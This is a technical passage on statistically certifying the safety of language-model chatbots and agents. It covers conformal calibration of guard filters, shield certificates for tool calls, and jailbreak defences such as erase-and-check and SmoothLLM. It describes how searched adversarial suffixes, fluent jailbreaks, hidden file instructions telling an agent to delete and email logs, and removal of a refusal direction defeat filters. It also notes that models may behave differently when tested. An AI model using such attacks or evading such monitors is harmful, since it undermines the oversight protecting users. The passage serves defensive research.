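This is the core of *conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. Its guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones because it is an average over calibration samples and has no separate confidence level. With 999 unsafe replies and t at the lowest score, the true miss rate is above 0.1% with probability 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or 37%. Reducing that risk to 5% takes 2,995 unsafe replies, the same number the scenario approach requires for one variable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points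 for most purposes. At an α of 10%, this typically keeps the true error rate between 8 and 12%, but it is too few points for rare failures.

Unsafe replies may also be hard to collect. If one reply in a thousand is unsafe before filtering, finding nine of them takes about 9,000 prompts. Nine are enough for an α of 10%, and the filtered chatbot then gives an unsafe reply about once in 10,000 prompts on average. The number of prompts the company needs is therefore again roughly one over the violation probability.

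Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the setting gets stricter. The company picks the least strict setting λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ) + 1) / (N+1) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on example i. The extra 1 assumes the worst about the new example. To see why this works, imagine choosing λ with the new example's real loss in place of the 1. By exchangeability, the new example's expected loss would then be at most α. The real loss is never more than 1, so the actual rule picks a setting at least as strict, and the expected loss can only be lower. If a stricter setting can increase the loss, the proof fails and the true risk can be far above α.

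In one test, a model marked polyps in medical images, and the target was to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average met the target, but the model must have missed more than 10% in many individual splits.

### What the score has to detect

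These guarantees hold for any risk score, including a useless one. If the scores are random numbers, a filter that catches 90% of unsafe replies also blocks about 90% of safe ones.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used a guard model to score a conversation after every turn and raised an alarm the first time the risk score crossed a single threshold. Whether the alarm is raised depends only on the highest score in the conversation, so a conversation of any length counts as one sample with one number. They calibrated the threshold to limit false alarms, and the limit held on both of their data sets of harmful content. On one data set, a guard trained for that task caught nearly all the unsafe outputs, but Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% on the other, a collection of red-teaming conversations. The certificate covers only false alarms, so it did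 not reveal this difference.

A company can instead bound the rate of missed detections by calibrating only on unsafe examples. Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematical solutions, where "unsafe" meant wrong. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but low limits caused many false alarms, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems.

The trade-off also appears in *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), which calibrated phishing-email classifiers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, calibration cut the share of legitimate emails flagged as phishing from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also cut the share of phishing emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. The language models' scores took only 10 or 11 distinct values, so the threshold could move only in large steps.

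### Choosing among several settings

A real filter may have several adjustable parts, such as two thresholds and a limit on how often the chatbot may rewrite a reply. Making one part stricter may not always reduce harm, so conformal risk control may not apply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List M settings before looking at the calibration data.
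2. For each setting, calculate a p-value, a bound on the chance of a result this good if the setting's true risk were above ε.
3. Certify the settings whose p-values are at most δ/M (the Bonferroni correction).
4. Use any certified setting, for example the one that blocks the fewest harmless replies.

With confidence 1−δ, all the certified settings have a failure rate of at most ε, so the company can choose among them using the same data. With 100 settings, an ε of 0.001 and 95% confidence, a setting needs about 7,600 prompts without a failure to be certified.

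If the company can guess which settings are safest, it can avoid the correction. It fixes an order in advance, say from strictest to loosest, tests each setting at the full δ and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. The company can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. A setting without failures then needs only 2,995 prompts, however long the list is. A poor order doesn't invalidate the certificate, but testing may stop before it reaches a useful setting.

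*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids the correction in another way, for a chain of filters in which the first one triggered determines the response. It chooses the thresholds one after another and keeps each filter's expected loss within a set limit. In the general formulation, this loss measures the downside of intervening, such as the inconvenience of a refusal, so limiting it doesn't by itself limit harm.

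### C-SafeGen: filtering while the model writes

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies Learn-then-Test to a filter that works during generation. A guard model checks the text after each *claim*, a passage that ends where the language model is likely to produce a full stop or line break. The filter keeps the claim only if the guard's probability for "safe" exceeds its probability for every harm category by a chosen margin. Otherwise the filter deletes the claim and the language model writes another. If the language model gets stuck, the filter randomly perturbs the model's internal state.

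One theorem bounds the risk of a fixed configuration of these settings from a calibration sample, and another uses Learn-then-Test to certify a set of configurations. The experiments tested two Llama 3.1 models on AdvBench and a similar collection, JailbreakBench, with added text optimised to break each model's safety training. With a certified risk limit of 0.10, every configuration tested stayed below the limit, and larger margins gave lower risk. The protocol took about 7 seconds per reply, or under 5 with stored intermediate results. Generating ten replies and picking the safest took over 40 seconds and left a higher risk.

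A limit of 0.10 is loose enough that 29 prompts can certify it at 95% confidence if every reply has a risk of zero. The inequalities in the proof also bound only the average risk, although the theorem is worded as if it bounded the risk of each reply. With an average of 0.10, one reply in ten could be certain to be unsafe.

A more serious problem is that "risk" here means one minus the probability the guard assigns to the reply being safe. The protocol rewrites claims until the guard approves, then measures success by a guard's score. Suppose every draft a model writes for some prompt is harmful, and the guard misses each one independently with a probability of 5%. The chance that a harmful draft gets through within 20 attempts is 64%, and the certificate would count it as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends heavily on the guard's quality. To certify a bound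 on actual harm, the company would need people to judge the final replies.

A third theorem states that, without the random perturbations, the protocol produces the same distribution as sampling whole replies and keeping only those the guard accepts. This is false in general. For example, say half of a model's replies open with claim A and half with claim B, both harmless. The next claim is always safe after A, but only 1% of the time after B. If the guard rejects whole replies, 99% of the replies it accepts open with A. The protocol goes back only one claim, so half of its replies still open with B. The error doesn't affect the risk bounds, which come from measuring the protocol's actual output.

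### A table of permitted tool calls

Language models increasingly act as agents that issue *tool calls*, commands to other software such as "delete this file". A *shield* is a program that checks each call and blocks those it doesn't permit. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) certify the shield so that the certificate covers any model whose calls it checks.

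The method reduces the agent's whole history to a few yes/no facts. In the file-system test, the four facts are whether the agent is in a protected directory, can write files, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. Together they define 16 states. The agent has six kinds of action, including HALT, which hands control to a person, so there are 96 pairs of state and action. A table has one row for each pair, giving the probability of each possible next state.

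The engineer estimates these probabilities from logs of past runs. Before looking at the logs, the engineer fixes a number of visits n₀ for each row and then uses exactly the first n₀. This matters because the agent's earlier results influence which rows it visits later. With R rows and k possible next states in a row, the true probabilities lie within a total distance

β = √( (2/n₀) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ) )

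of the estimates, for all rows at once with confidence 1−δ.

To get the certificate, the engineer works backwards from the end of the task. Unsafe states have a risk of 1. At each earlier step, the calculation assumes the most dangerous permitted action and the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the logs. The result bounds the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps for every controller restricted to the actions the shield permits, even an adversarial one. The company can therefore replace the language model without a new certificate, whereas direct testing must be repeated after every change. It can also design the shield from the same logs, because the confidence statement covers all rows, whichever actions the shield permits.

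If the logs contain fewer than n₀ visits to a row, the calculation allows any probabilities over the possible next states. If one of those states is unsafe, the row's risk is 1 and its bound is vacuous. The shield can then block the action, but if the task needs that action, the engineer has to collect more logs.

The samples must therefore still provide coverage, but of a table instead of the input space. Four facts give 96 rows, but 20 facts would give about 6.3 million, and 1,000 visits to each would take 6.3 billion logged calls. Small probabilities also require many visits to each row. With 96 rows, four possible next states, 1,000 visits and 95% confidence, β is 0.14, so the calculation can move about 7 percentage points of probability to the worst outcome at a single step. Reducing this to 0.1 points takes about 5 million visits per row.

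Baheri and Wei checked the bound on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. With 12,000 logged runs, the certified upper bound on risk for a 16-step task was 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. For the same shield, the bound fell from 18.9% with 3,000 runs to 2.3% with 120,000. The bound held in all 100 repetitions at each of two sample sizes.

The file-system test used 4,000 logs of a competent agent that never took a dangerous route. A shield that treated unseen events as impossible certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller operating under it caused harm every time. The robust shield also certified zero risk, and it stopped the adversary while blocking only 4.2% of the pairs. Its guarantee depends on the engineer's list of each call's possible outcomes, and fails if the list omits one. With 4,000 visits per row, permitting a call that had harm among its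 listed outcomes would normally have raised the bound by about three percentage points.

Seven controllers then ran behind the same shield, six of them versions of the open language model Qwen2.5. In 39 of each controller's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The controllers caused harm in 0 to 84.7% of runs without the shield, and in none of the 1,050 runs with it. Without the shield, the 7-billion-weight model at its most predictable setting followed the hidden instruction in 31 of its 39 attacked runs. The shield stopped all 31, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%.

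The certificate also assumes that the yes/no facts include everything in the history that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, a statistical test detected the problem in four of seven rows. They stress that such a test can show that a set of facts is inadequate but cannot prove that it is adequate. If hidden history can shift the probabilities by a total distance of η, the bound for a task of T steps rises by up to Tη/2. For a ten-step task, an η of 0.08 can raise the bound by as much as 40 percentage points.

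### A small safety network for robots

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits a robot's control system in two. A large model processes camera images and instructions and reduces them to 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines these with 2 to 11 readings from safety sensors and chooses the action. The specification refers only to the sensors. For example, the robot must not drive forward if its laser scanner detects an obstacle within 20 centimetres ahead. Verification covers every value the large model could output, so the result holds however inaccurate that output is.

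The verifier divides the small network's input space into boxes and samples points in them. With 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the volume it certifies is unsafe. During operation, the robot carries out actions unchanged when the input is in the certified region. Elsewhere, a shield replaces any action that breaks the specification.

| Task | Certified volume | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
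|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. With only 18 runs, the upper bound on the collision rate with the shield is about 15%.

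Corsi and colleagues also convert the volumes into bounds on behaviour. A robot doesn't visit all inputs equally, so the bounds include a factor D, the highest density of visits relative to an even spread:

- share of steps with a violation ≤ 0.005 · D · certified volume
- share of steps in which the shield is active ≤ D · uncertified volume

The uncertified volume therefore limits how often the shield can interfere. It doesn't limit violations, because the shield is active there. The remaining violations come from the region that was wrongly certified.

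With evenly spread visits, D is 1 and the violation bound for the custom indoor model is 0.4%. If the robot instead used only half of the range of each of the network's 23 inputs, evenly, D would be 2²³, or about 8 million, and both bounds would be vacuous. The bounds therefore still depend on the input dimension through D, which is also unknown in practice. Checking the sensor rules at every step would avoid the wrongly certified region, although it could take more computing time.

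The approach works only for dangers that the safety sensors can detect. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass placed too near the edge of a table, which a distance sensor can't detect as a hazard. Dangerous instructions from a chatbot are even harder to detect, because no short list of sensor readings defines them.

### Hidden groups and filters that block everything

A filter can meet its certified average and still fail every time for one group. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a method meets a 90% target by being right for everyone in a group that makes up 90% of the population and wrong for everyone else. A chatbot filter with the same target could likewise miss every unsafe reply in a language that accounts for 10% of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed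 most often in English, so the company can't assume that English is the safest language.

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, which requires about 1/α unsafe replies per group. With ten languages, 14 kinds of harm and an α of 1%, there are 140 groups, which together require about 13,900 unsafe replies. Correcting for making 140 claims at once would increase that number.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions they could decline to answer. With one threshold for all questions, the error rate exceeded its limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With separate thresholds for each group and subgroup, two of three models had no observed violations on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered fell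 by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of them declined every question.

A model that never answers makes no errors, and a shield that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero. The certificate alone doesn't show whether a system is useful, so the developer also has to report how many harmless requests the system refuses or how many tasks it completes.

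## What happens when prompts drift or an attacker chooses them?

Suppose a company certifies its chatbot on prompts from last month's distribution, P, but this month's prompts come from a different distribution, Q. The *total variation distance* τ between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of prompts. The prompts that lead to unsafe replies form such a set, so

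violation probability under Q ≤ ε + τ.

Another bound applies if no prompt becomes more than r times as likely as before. No set of prompts can then become more than r times as likely either, so

violation probability under Q ≤ r·ε.

The two bounds can differ widely. Suppose homework questions rise from 10% to 20% of all prompts when the school year starts, and the other prompts keep their relative proportions. Then τ is 0.1 and r is 2. With an ε of 0.001, the bound with τ is 10.1% and the bound with r is 0.2%. About 6,000 clean tests instead of 2,995 would bring the bound with r below 0.1%, but no number of tests can bring ε + τ below 10%. However, r is infinite if users start sending prompts that P never generates, such as questions about a new drug, while τ stays small as long as such prompts are rare.

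Learning theorists use the limit r to restrict an opponent. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) states it as an inequality for every set of inputs, with 1/σ in place of r. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021), the opponent sees everything so far and then picks the distribution of the next input within this limit. Learning is still nearly as easy as with independent data. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes the restriction as "an approximation to independence", but it does not apply to an attacker who can type any prompt.

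If the company knows how much more likely each prompt has become, it can reweight its old tests, as *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) suggests. One simple way is to keep each test with probability Q(x)/P(x) divided by r. The tests it keeps are independent draws from Q, but it keeps only about one in r. If r is 10, about 300 of 2,995 tests remain, enough for an ε of 1%. In practice, the company has to estimate the weights. In the image experiments of *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021), the guarantee held reliably only when the calculation allowed for errors in the estimated weights. Estimating the weights is harder for prompts, because almost every long prompt is unique.

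*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) instead measures how far the inputs move. It adds a penalty equal to the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance inputs must move to turn P into Q. If every load a robot lifts gets 1% heavier, τ may be close to 1 while this penalty is small. The penalty works badly for prompts because one changed word can make a reply unsafe, so with distance measured in tokens, it reaches 100% as soon as the average prompt changes by one token. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose guarantees for language-model agents that weaken in proportion to drift, but acknowledge that nobody yet has a suitable measure of distance for language.

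### Hostile users and repeated attempts

Suppose that one user in a thousand is hostile, that everyone sends one prompt, and that a hostile user's prompt always works. The hostile prompts add at most 0.001 to τ, so with an ε of 0.001 the violation probability is at most about 0.002. At ten million prompts a day, that allows about 20,000 unsafe replies, half of them to hostile users. Testing more ordinary prompts lowers ε but not τ. With 3 million clean tests, ε is 10⁻⁶, and the bound still allows about 10,000 unsafe replies a day. Hostile users may also send more prompts than others. If each of them sends 50 while everyone else sends one, they account for about 5% of the traffic, and the bound rises to about 5%.

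A persistent user can also rely on luck. If somebody sends k prompts drawn independently from P, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is at most

1 − (1−ε)^k.

With an ε of 0.001, this limit is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The limit also holds for someone who draws one random prompt and sends it k times, since they waste all k attempts if that prompt never fails. To keep the risk to 1% over 1,000 attempts, the company needs an ε of about 10⁻⁵, which takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

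The formula fails if the user chooses which prompt to retry. In the *Lumos* experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues certified ten prompts separately, each with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For Qwen3-4B, the average range for the probability of a safe reply was 52 to 76%, but for three of the ten prompts the upper limit was only 21%. An attacker who used only those three prompts with the same jailbreaks would get an unsafe reply at least 79% of the time.

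The company can include attacks in the prompt distribution P. Lamb and colleagues point out that their certificates don't restrict what P contains, so it may include jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. But the certificate holds only if the mix of prompts stays the same after certification, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that mix.

### Attackers who search

An attacker who can search defeats every bound that averages over prompts. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe replies only to a set of prompts with a total probability of 10⁻¹² under P. It would pass any feasible number of random tests, yet the attacker needs only one prompt from the set. If the attacker sends only that prompt, τ is practically 1 and r is at least 10¹², so both bounds are vacuous. Attackers look for such a prompt by altering one slightly, checking whether the model has come closer to complying, and continuing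 from the best version, rather than by random sampling, which would take about a trillion attempts.

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues trained a small filter that recognised all 120 harmful requests in a test set. By the zero-failure rule, its miss rate on similar requests is at most 2.5% with 95% confidence. An automated search then found 12-token endings that made the filter miss every request.

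Random testing assumes that the tests sample the behaviour users will see. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks this assumption.

A guarantee that holds against an attacker searching for harmful prompts has to cover every prompt in some large family. For example, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker can choose from about 10⁹⁰ 20-token endings for a single request.

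### Erasing the attacker's text

Kumar and colleagues propose a defence, *erase-and-check*, that covers all those endings with 21 runs of a safety filter. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by deleting the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so if the filter flags that request alone, erase-and-check also blocks it with any such ending attached.

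The tester therefore only has to measure the filter on unaltered harmful requests. Llama 2, a language model used as the filter, detected 92% of 520 such requests, and the small trained filter detected all 120 in its test. The guarantee accounts for the worst-case ending but is still an average over requests, so an attacker can use one of the 8% that Llama 2 misses, or reword a request until the filter no longer recognises it as harmful.

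More general attacks require many more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the number of checks is roughly the length of the prompt times the limit. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the defence has to check every possible subset of tokens up to the limit, which is about 1.3 billion checks for a 100-token prompt and a limit of six. In the experiments, where safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, the small filter took 0.3 seconds per prompt for up to two scattered tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

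Each check may also block a harmless prompt by mistake. Erase-and-check still let through 97 to 98% of safe prompts when it guarded against attack endings of up to 20 tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, this share fell faster when the defence covered a run of attack tokens anywhere in the prompt than when it covered only endings.

### Voting over altered copies

An image classifier can use *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The guarantee holds for every image within a certain distance of the original, and it requires sampling noisy copies of that one image rather than covering the input space. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out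 that this noise is continuous and has no direct equivalent for text, and proposes deleting random parts of the prompt instead.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used random typing errors as the noise. Their system makes N copies of the prompt, changes perhaps 10% of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the chatbot. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority, either complying or refusing. Let p be the probability that one altered copy draws a safe reply. For an even N, with ties counted as safe,

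Pr[the vote blocks the attack] = Σ (t = N/2 to N) C(N, t) pᵗ (1−p)^(N−t).

With ten copies, a p of 0.8 gives 99.4%, but a p of 0.4 gives 37%, which is worse than a single altered copy.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a simple rule for any defence of this kind. The vote fails with probability at most ε if

p ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N ).

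For ten copies and an ε of 5%, the rule requires a p of 0.89, although 0.70 is enough by the exact sum. The paper also argues that altering the prompt heavily enough guarantees a high p, but this treats a Lipschitz constant as a minimum rate of improvement, when it is a maximum.

A vote therefore helps only if p is already high. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails whenever k or more characters of the attacker's text change. They had observed that automated attacks often append nonsense strings, and that changing 10% of the characters in these strings could cut their success rate below 1%.

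Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion weights. The success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. They therefore call an attack *(k, ε)-unstable* if it still succeeds after k or more changes with probability at most ε. This gives

p ≥ (1−ε) · Pr[at least k of the changes fall in the attacker's text].

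In their worked example, the attacker writes 100 of a prompt's 240 characters, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, p is at least 93%. They suggest ten copies to block 95% of attacks, but by the formula a vote over ten copies would fail about once in 50,000 attacks.

That figure is valid only if every attack is equally fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average success rate of many attacks. Suppose 5% of attacks survived any alteration and the rest survived none. The average would be the same, but the vote would fail on 5% of attacks however many copies it used, and an attacker would look for those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. They also found that attacks in persuasive, ordinary language survived character changes better than nonsense strings did.

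Fluent attacks also fall outside the assumptions of erase-and-check. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested such attacks on six open models. They succeeded 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check.

Erase-and-check gives the stronger guarantee against added text because it needs only one flagged version, not a majority. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a majority vote instead, 20 erasures could certify endings of at most ten tokens. Voting over ten copies also takes ten times as much computation per reply, and the typing errors make answers to harmless prompts somewhat worse.

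### Limiting what the model can output

A guarantee can cover every possible prompt if it limits the output instead. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. They train a small second model, the guide, only on text about the permitted subject. The main model L proposes a reply y with |y| tokens, and the system accepts it only if

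L(y | prompt) ≤ 2^(c·|y|) · G(y),

where G(y) is the probability that the guide gives to the reply without seeing the prompt, and c sets the tolerance. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. On each try, the chance that the main model proposes y and the system accepts it is either zero or at most the right-hand side. So for every prompt,

Pr[the system outputs y] ≤ T · 2^(c·|y|) · G(y).

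This bound does not depend on the prompt, so nobody has to cover the space of prompts. If c is 5, the main model's probability can exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 32 per token. If the guide gives each token of a 50-token off-topic reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound for a single try is (32/1,000)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵. If the guide gives each token of a medical reply a probability of 1 in 10, the bound is above 1, so it restricts nothing.

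Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions. At a tolerance where the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. Tighter limits made the chatbot less useful. The main model's score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ on the off-topic sample texts, and to 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

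Each bound applies to one exact text. There may be far more than 10¹⁰ ways to word a set of dangerous instructions, and a company would have to add up the bounds for all of them to bound the chance of getting any. Emde and colleagues consider that sum intractable, so they report the worst bound in a finite sample of forbidden texts. The sample therefore has to cover the possible outputs instead of the possible prompts. For a company that handles ten requests a second and tolerates one reply from the forbidden sample per year, they suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹. That limit is low enough for a single text, but for a sample of 1,000 texts it would allow about 300 such replies a year.

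The guide also ignores context. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" to a question about tax reports, and the system might accept the same answer to a question about how often to shower. The system may also miss a medical chatbot's recommendation of ten times the right dose, because the answer stays on topic and a small guide is unlikely to give the two doses very different probabilities. The method suits chatbots with a narrow purpose, since a general chatbot may discuss almost anything, which leaves the guide little to exclude.

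### Agents whose steps depend on each other

The steps in an agent's run are not independent samples. If the agent deletes the wrong file at step 3, every later step starts from the damaged state. The simplest solution is to count the whole run as one sample, as C3LLM does with conversations. If each run starts with a new task from P and a clean environment, the runs are independent even though their steps are not. If 299 runs all finish without harm, the chance of harm per run is at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

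The chance of any failure in a run is at most the sum of its steps' failure probabilities, even if the steps depend on each other. This is called a *union bound*. If the limit for a 100-step run is 1%, the bound requires that the average step fail at most once in 10,000 times. Certifying this takes about 30,000 randomly chosen steps, each from a separate run, which is a hundred times as many runs as testing whole runs requires. The union bound is more useful when the parts of an agent already have their own certificates.

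The union bound is also pessimistic when steps tend to fail together. Suppose three steps each fail in 1% of runs, and always in the same runs. Then 1% of runs fail, but the union bound adds the three probabilities and gives 3%. With two steps, one can correct the sum by subtracting the probability that both fail. With three, subtracting this for all three pairs wrongly gives zero. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) identifies this mistake and subtracts only pairs that link the steps without forming a loop. In this example, it subtracts two pairs and gets the correct 1%.

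Bensalem and colleagues make this mistake in one of their bounds for an agent with three safety layers. The first layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions and rules, the second checks whether the agent may act in its surroundings, and the third controls its movements. If all three layers failed together in 1% of runs, the bound would certify the agent as 100% safe.

*Martingale* bounds can use every step of a run, because they are based on the chance of failure at each step given everything that happened before it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a version that works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each bet is that the agent won't fail at the next step. A safe step multiplies the stake by up to 1/(1−ε), which makes the bet fair if the failure probability is exactly ε. If the probability is at least ε at every step, the stake can't grow on average,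 and it has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ.

With an ε of 1% and a δ of 5%, the stake passes 20 after 299 safe steps, the same number that independent tests would require. With bets this large, a single failure loses the whole stake. With smaller bets, the stake survives some failures but grows more slowly. The tester can check the stake after every step instead of fixing N in advance. But a stake of 20 is evidence only that the risk was 1% or lower on at least one step so far. To conclude that the agent is safe now, *Conformal Selective Acting* must assume that a setting that has become safe stays safe for the period in question. That assumption can fail if the agent reads a hidden instruction at its next step.

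Bensalem and colleagues argue that standard PAC theory is "not directly applicable" to agents, for three reasons:

- Each step depends on the earlier ones.
- The uncertainty grows when a certificate combines estimates for several layers.
- Layers that share one language model may all fail at once.

Martingale bounds may partly account for dependence between steps, as may bounds that assume this dependence fades over time. Nobody has yet extended either kind to agents with several different layers and runs of varying length.

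Their argument is convincing for certificates that combine steps or layers, but it doesn't rule out sampling whole runs. They also object that the same instruction can produce different plans. That alone is no obstacle, because a frozen system that chooses its plans at random still produces independent runs. The union bound also remains valid when failures are shared, though it becomes too cautious, as they say themselves. Shared failures are dangerous when layers back one another up. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks, both miss 0.01% of attacks when they fail independently, but 1% when they always fail together.

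A certificate based on sampling whole runs covers only runs of the length tested. It also averages over P, so it doesn't cover an attacker who plants instructions in the files the agent reads. Baheri and Wei's shield certificate does cover this case for the harms it defines, because it holds for every controller, provided that its yes/no facts capture everything relevant in the agent's history.

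## Can very rare failures be bounded with fewer tests?

To certify a violation probability of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence, a company needs about 3 billion clean tests if it can see only prompts and judged replies. The proof of that limit assumes the tester knows nothing about where failures lie. A company that knows more may need far fewer tests. Suppose its chatbot can fail only on prompts that combine three unusual features, each of which appears independently in 1% of prompts, so that one prompt in a million has all three. If the company tests 2,995 of these prompts and sees no failure, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of them fail, and therefore that the overall violation probability V is at most 10⁻⁹.

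The whole saving comes from the assumption that no failure lies elsewhere, which the 2,995 tests can't check. Companies rarely know that much about a language model. With weaker knowledge they get weaker results:

| What the tester knows or assumes | What the tester can get |
|---|---|
| Every place where a failure could lie | An upper bound |
| How likely the model is to produce each reply | A lower bound or an estimate |
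| The network's weights and the input distribution | An estimate |
| How risk is spread among the riskiest prompts | A forecast |

### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* draws the tests from a different distribution Q, the *proposal*, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the change. If f(x) is 1 when prompt x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise,

V = E over x from Q [ f(x) · P(x)/Q(x) ].

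The *weight* of a prompt x is the ratio P(x)/Q(x). If Q produces a prompt a thousand times as often as P does, a failure on that prompt counts as a thousandth of a failure.

If the chatbot fails on every prompt that has all three features, V is 10⁻⁶. Suppose the tester writes prompts in which each feature appears half the time. One prompt in eight then fails, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8×10⁻⁶, so the weighted average is still V. About 700 prompts are enough for a standard error of 10% of V, whereas plain sampling would take 100 million. If each feature appears in 99% of the prompts, nearly every prompt fails and the failures all have equal weight, so about three prompts are enough.

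The next case adds a second fault that the tester doesn't know about. It also has a probability of 10⁻⁶ but occurs only on prompts with none of the three features. The table gives the number of prompts needed for a standard error of 10%.

| Test prompts containing each feature | First fault only | Both faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (plain sampling) | 100 million | 50 million |
| 50% | 700 | 190 million |
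| 99% | 3 | 24 trillion |

The proposal that was almost perfect for one fault is now about 500,000 times worse than plain sampling, because it produces the second fault only once in about 10¹² prompts and each occurrence has a weight of about 970,000. The tester would probably never find out, because after a thousand prompts the estimate would be 10⁻⁶ with a tiny apparent error, even if the second fault had a probability of 10⁻³.

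*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a general rule for the number of samples, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates for rare events. About e^KL samples are needed, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the distribution of failures under P. For plain sampling, KL is ln(1/V), so the rule gives the familiar 1/V. The rule works only when the logarithm of the weight stays close to its average across failures. With two very different faults it does not, and for the 99% proposal the rule gives about 500,000 samples, which is far too few. Calculating KL also requires knowing how the failures are distributed, which the tester does not know.

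### A less safe copy of the model

For language models, the proposal can be a second model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a language model's randomly sampled reply to a given prompt is harmful. They first showed that this chance is often small but not zero. On 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% when it always picked the most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, at least one reply was harmful for 74% of requests. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

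Their proposal is the same model with its tendency to refuse partly removed. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, take the average difference as a "refusal direction", and subtract part of it while the model writes. The altered model complies far more often. Both models assign a probability to every token, so the weight of a reply is easy to calculate. However, the weight is a product over all the reply's tokens, so it can become extreme.

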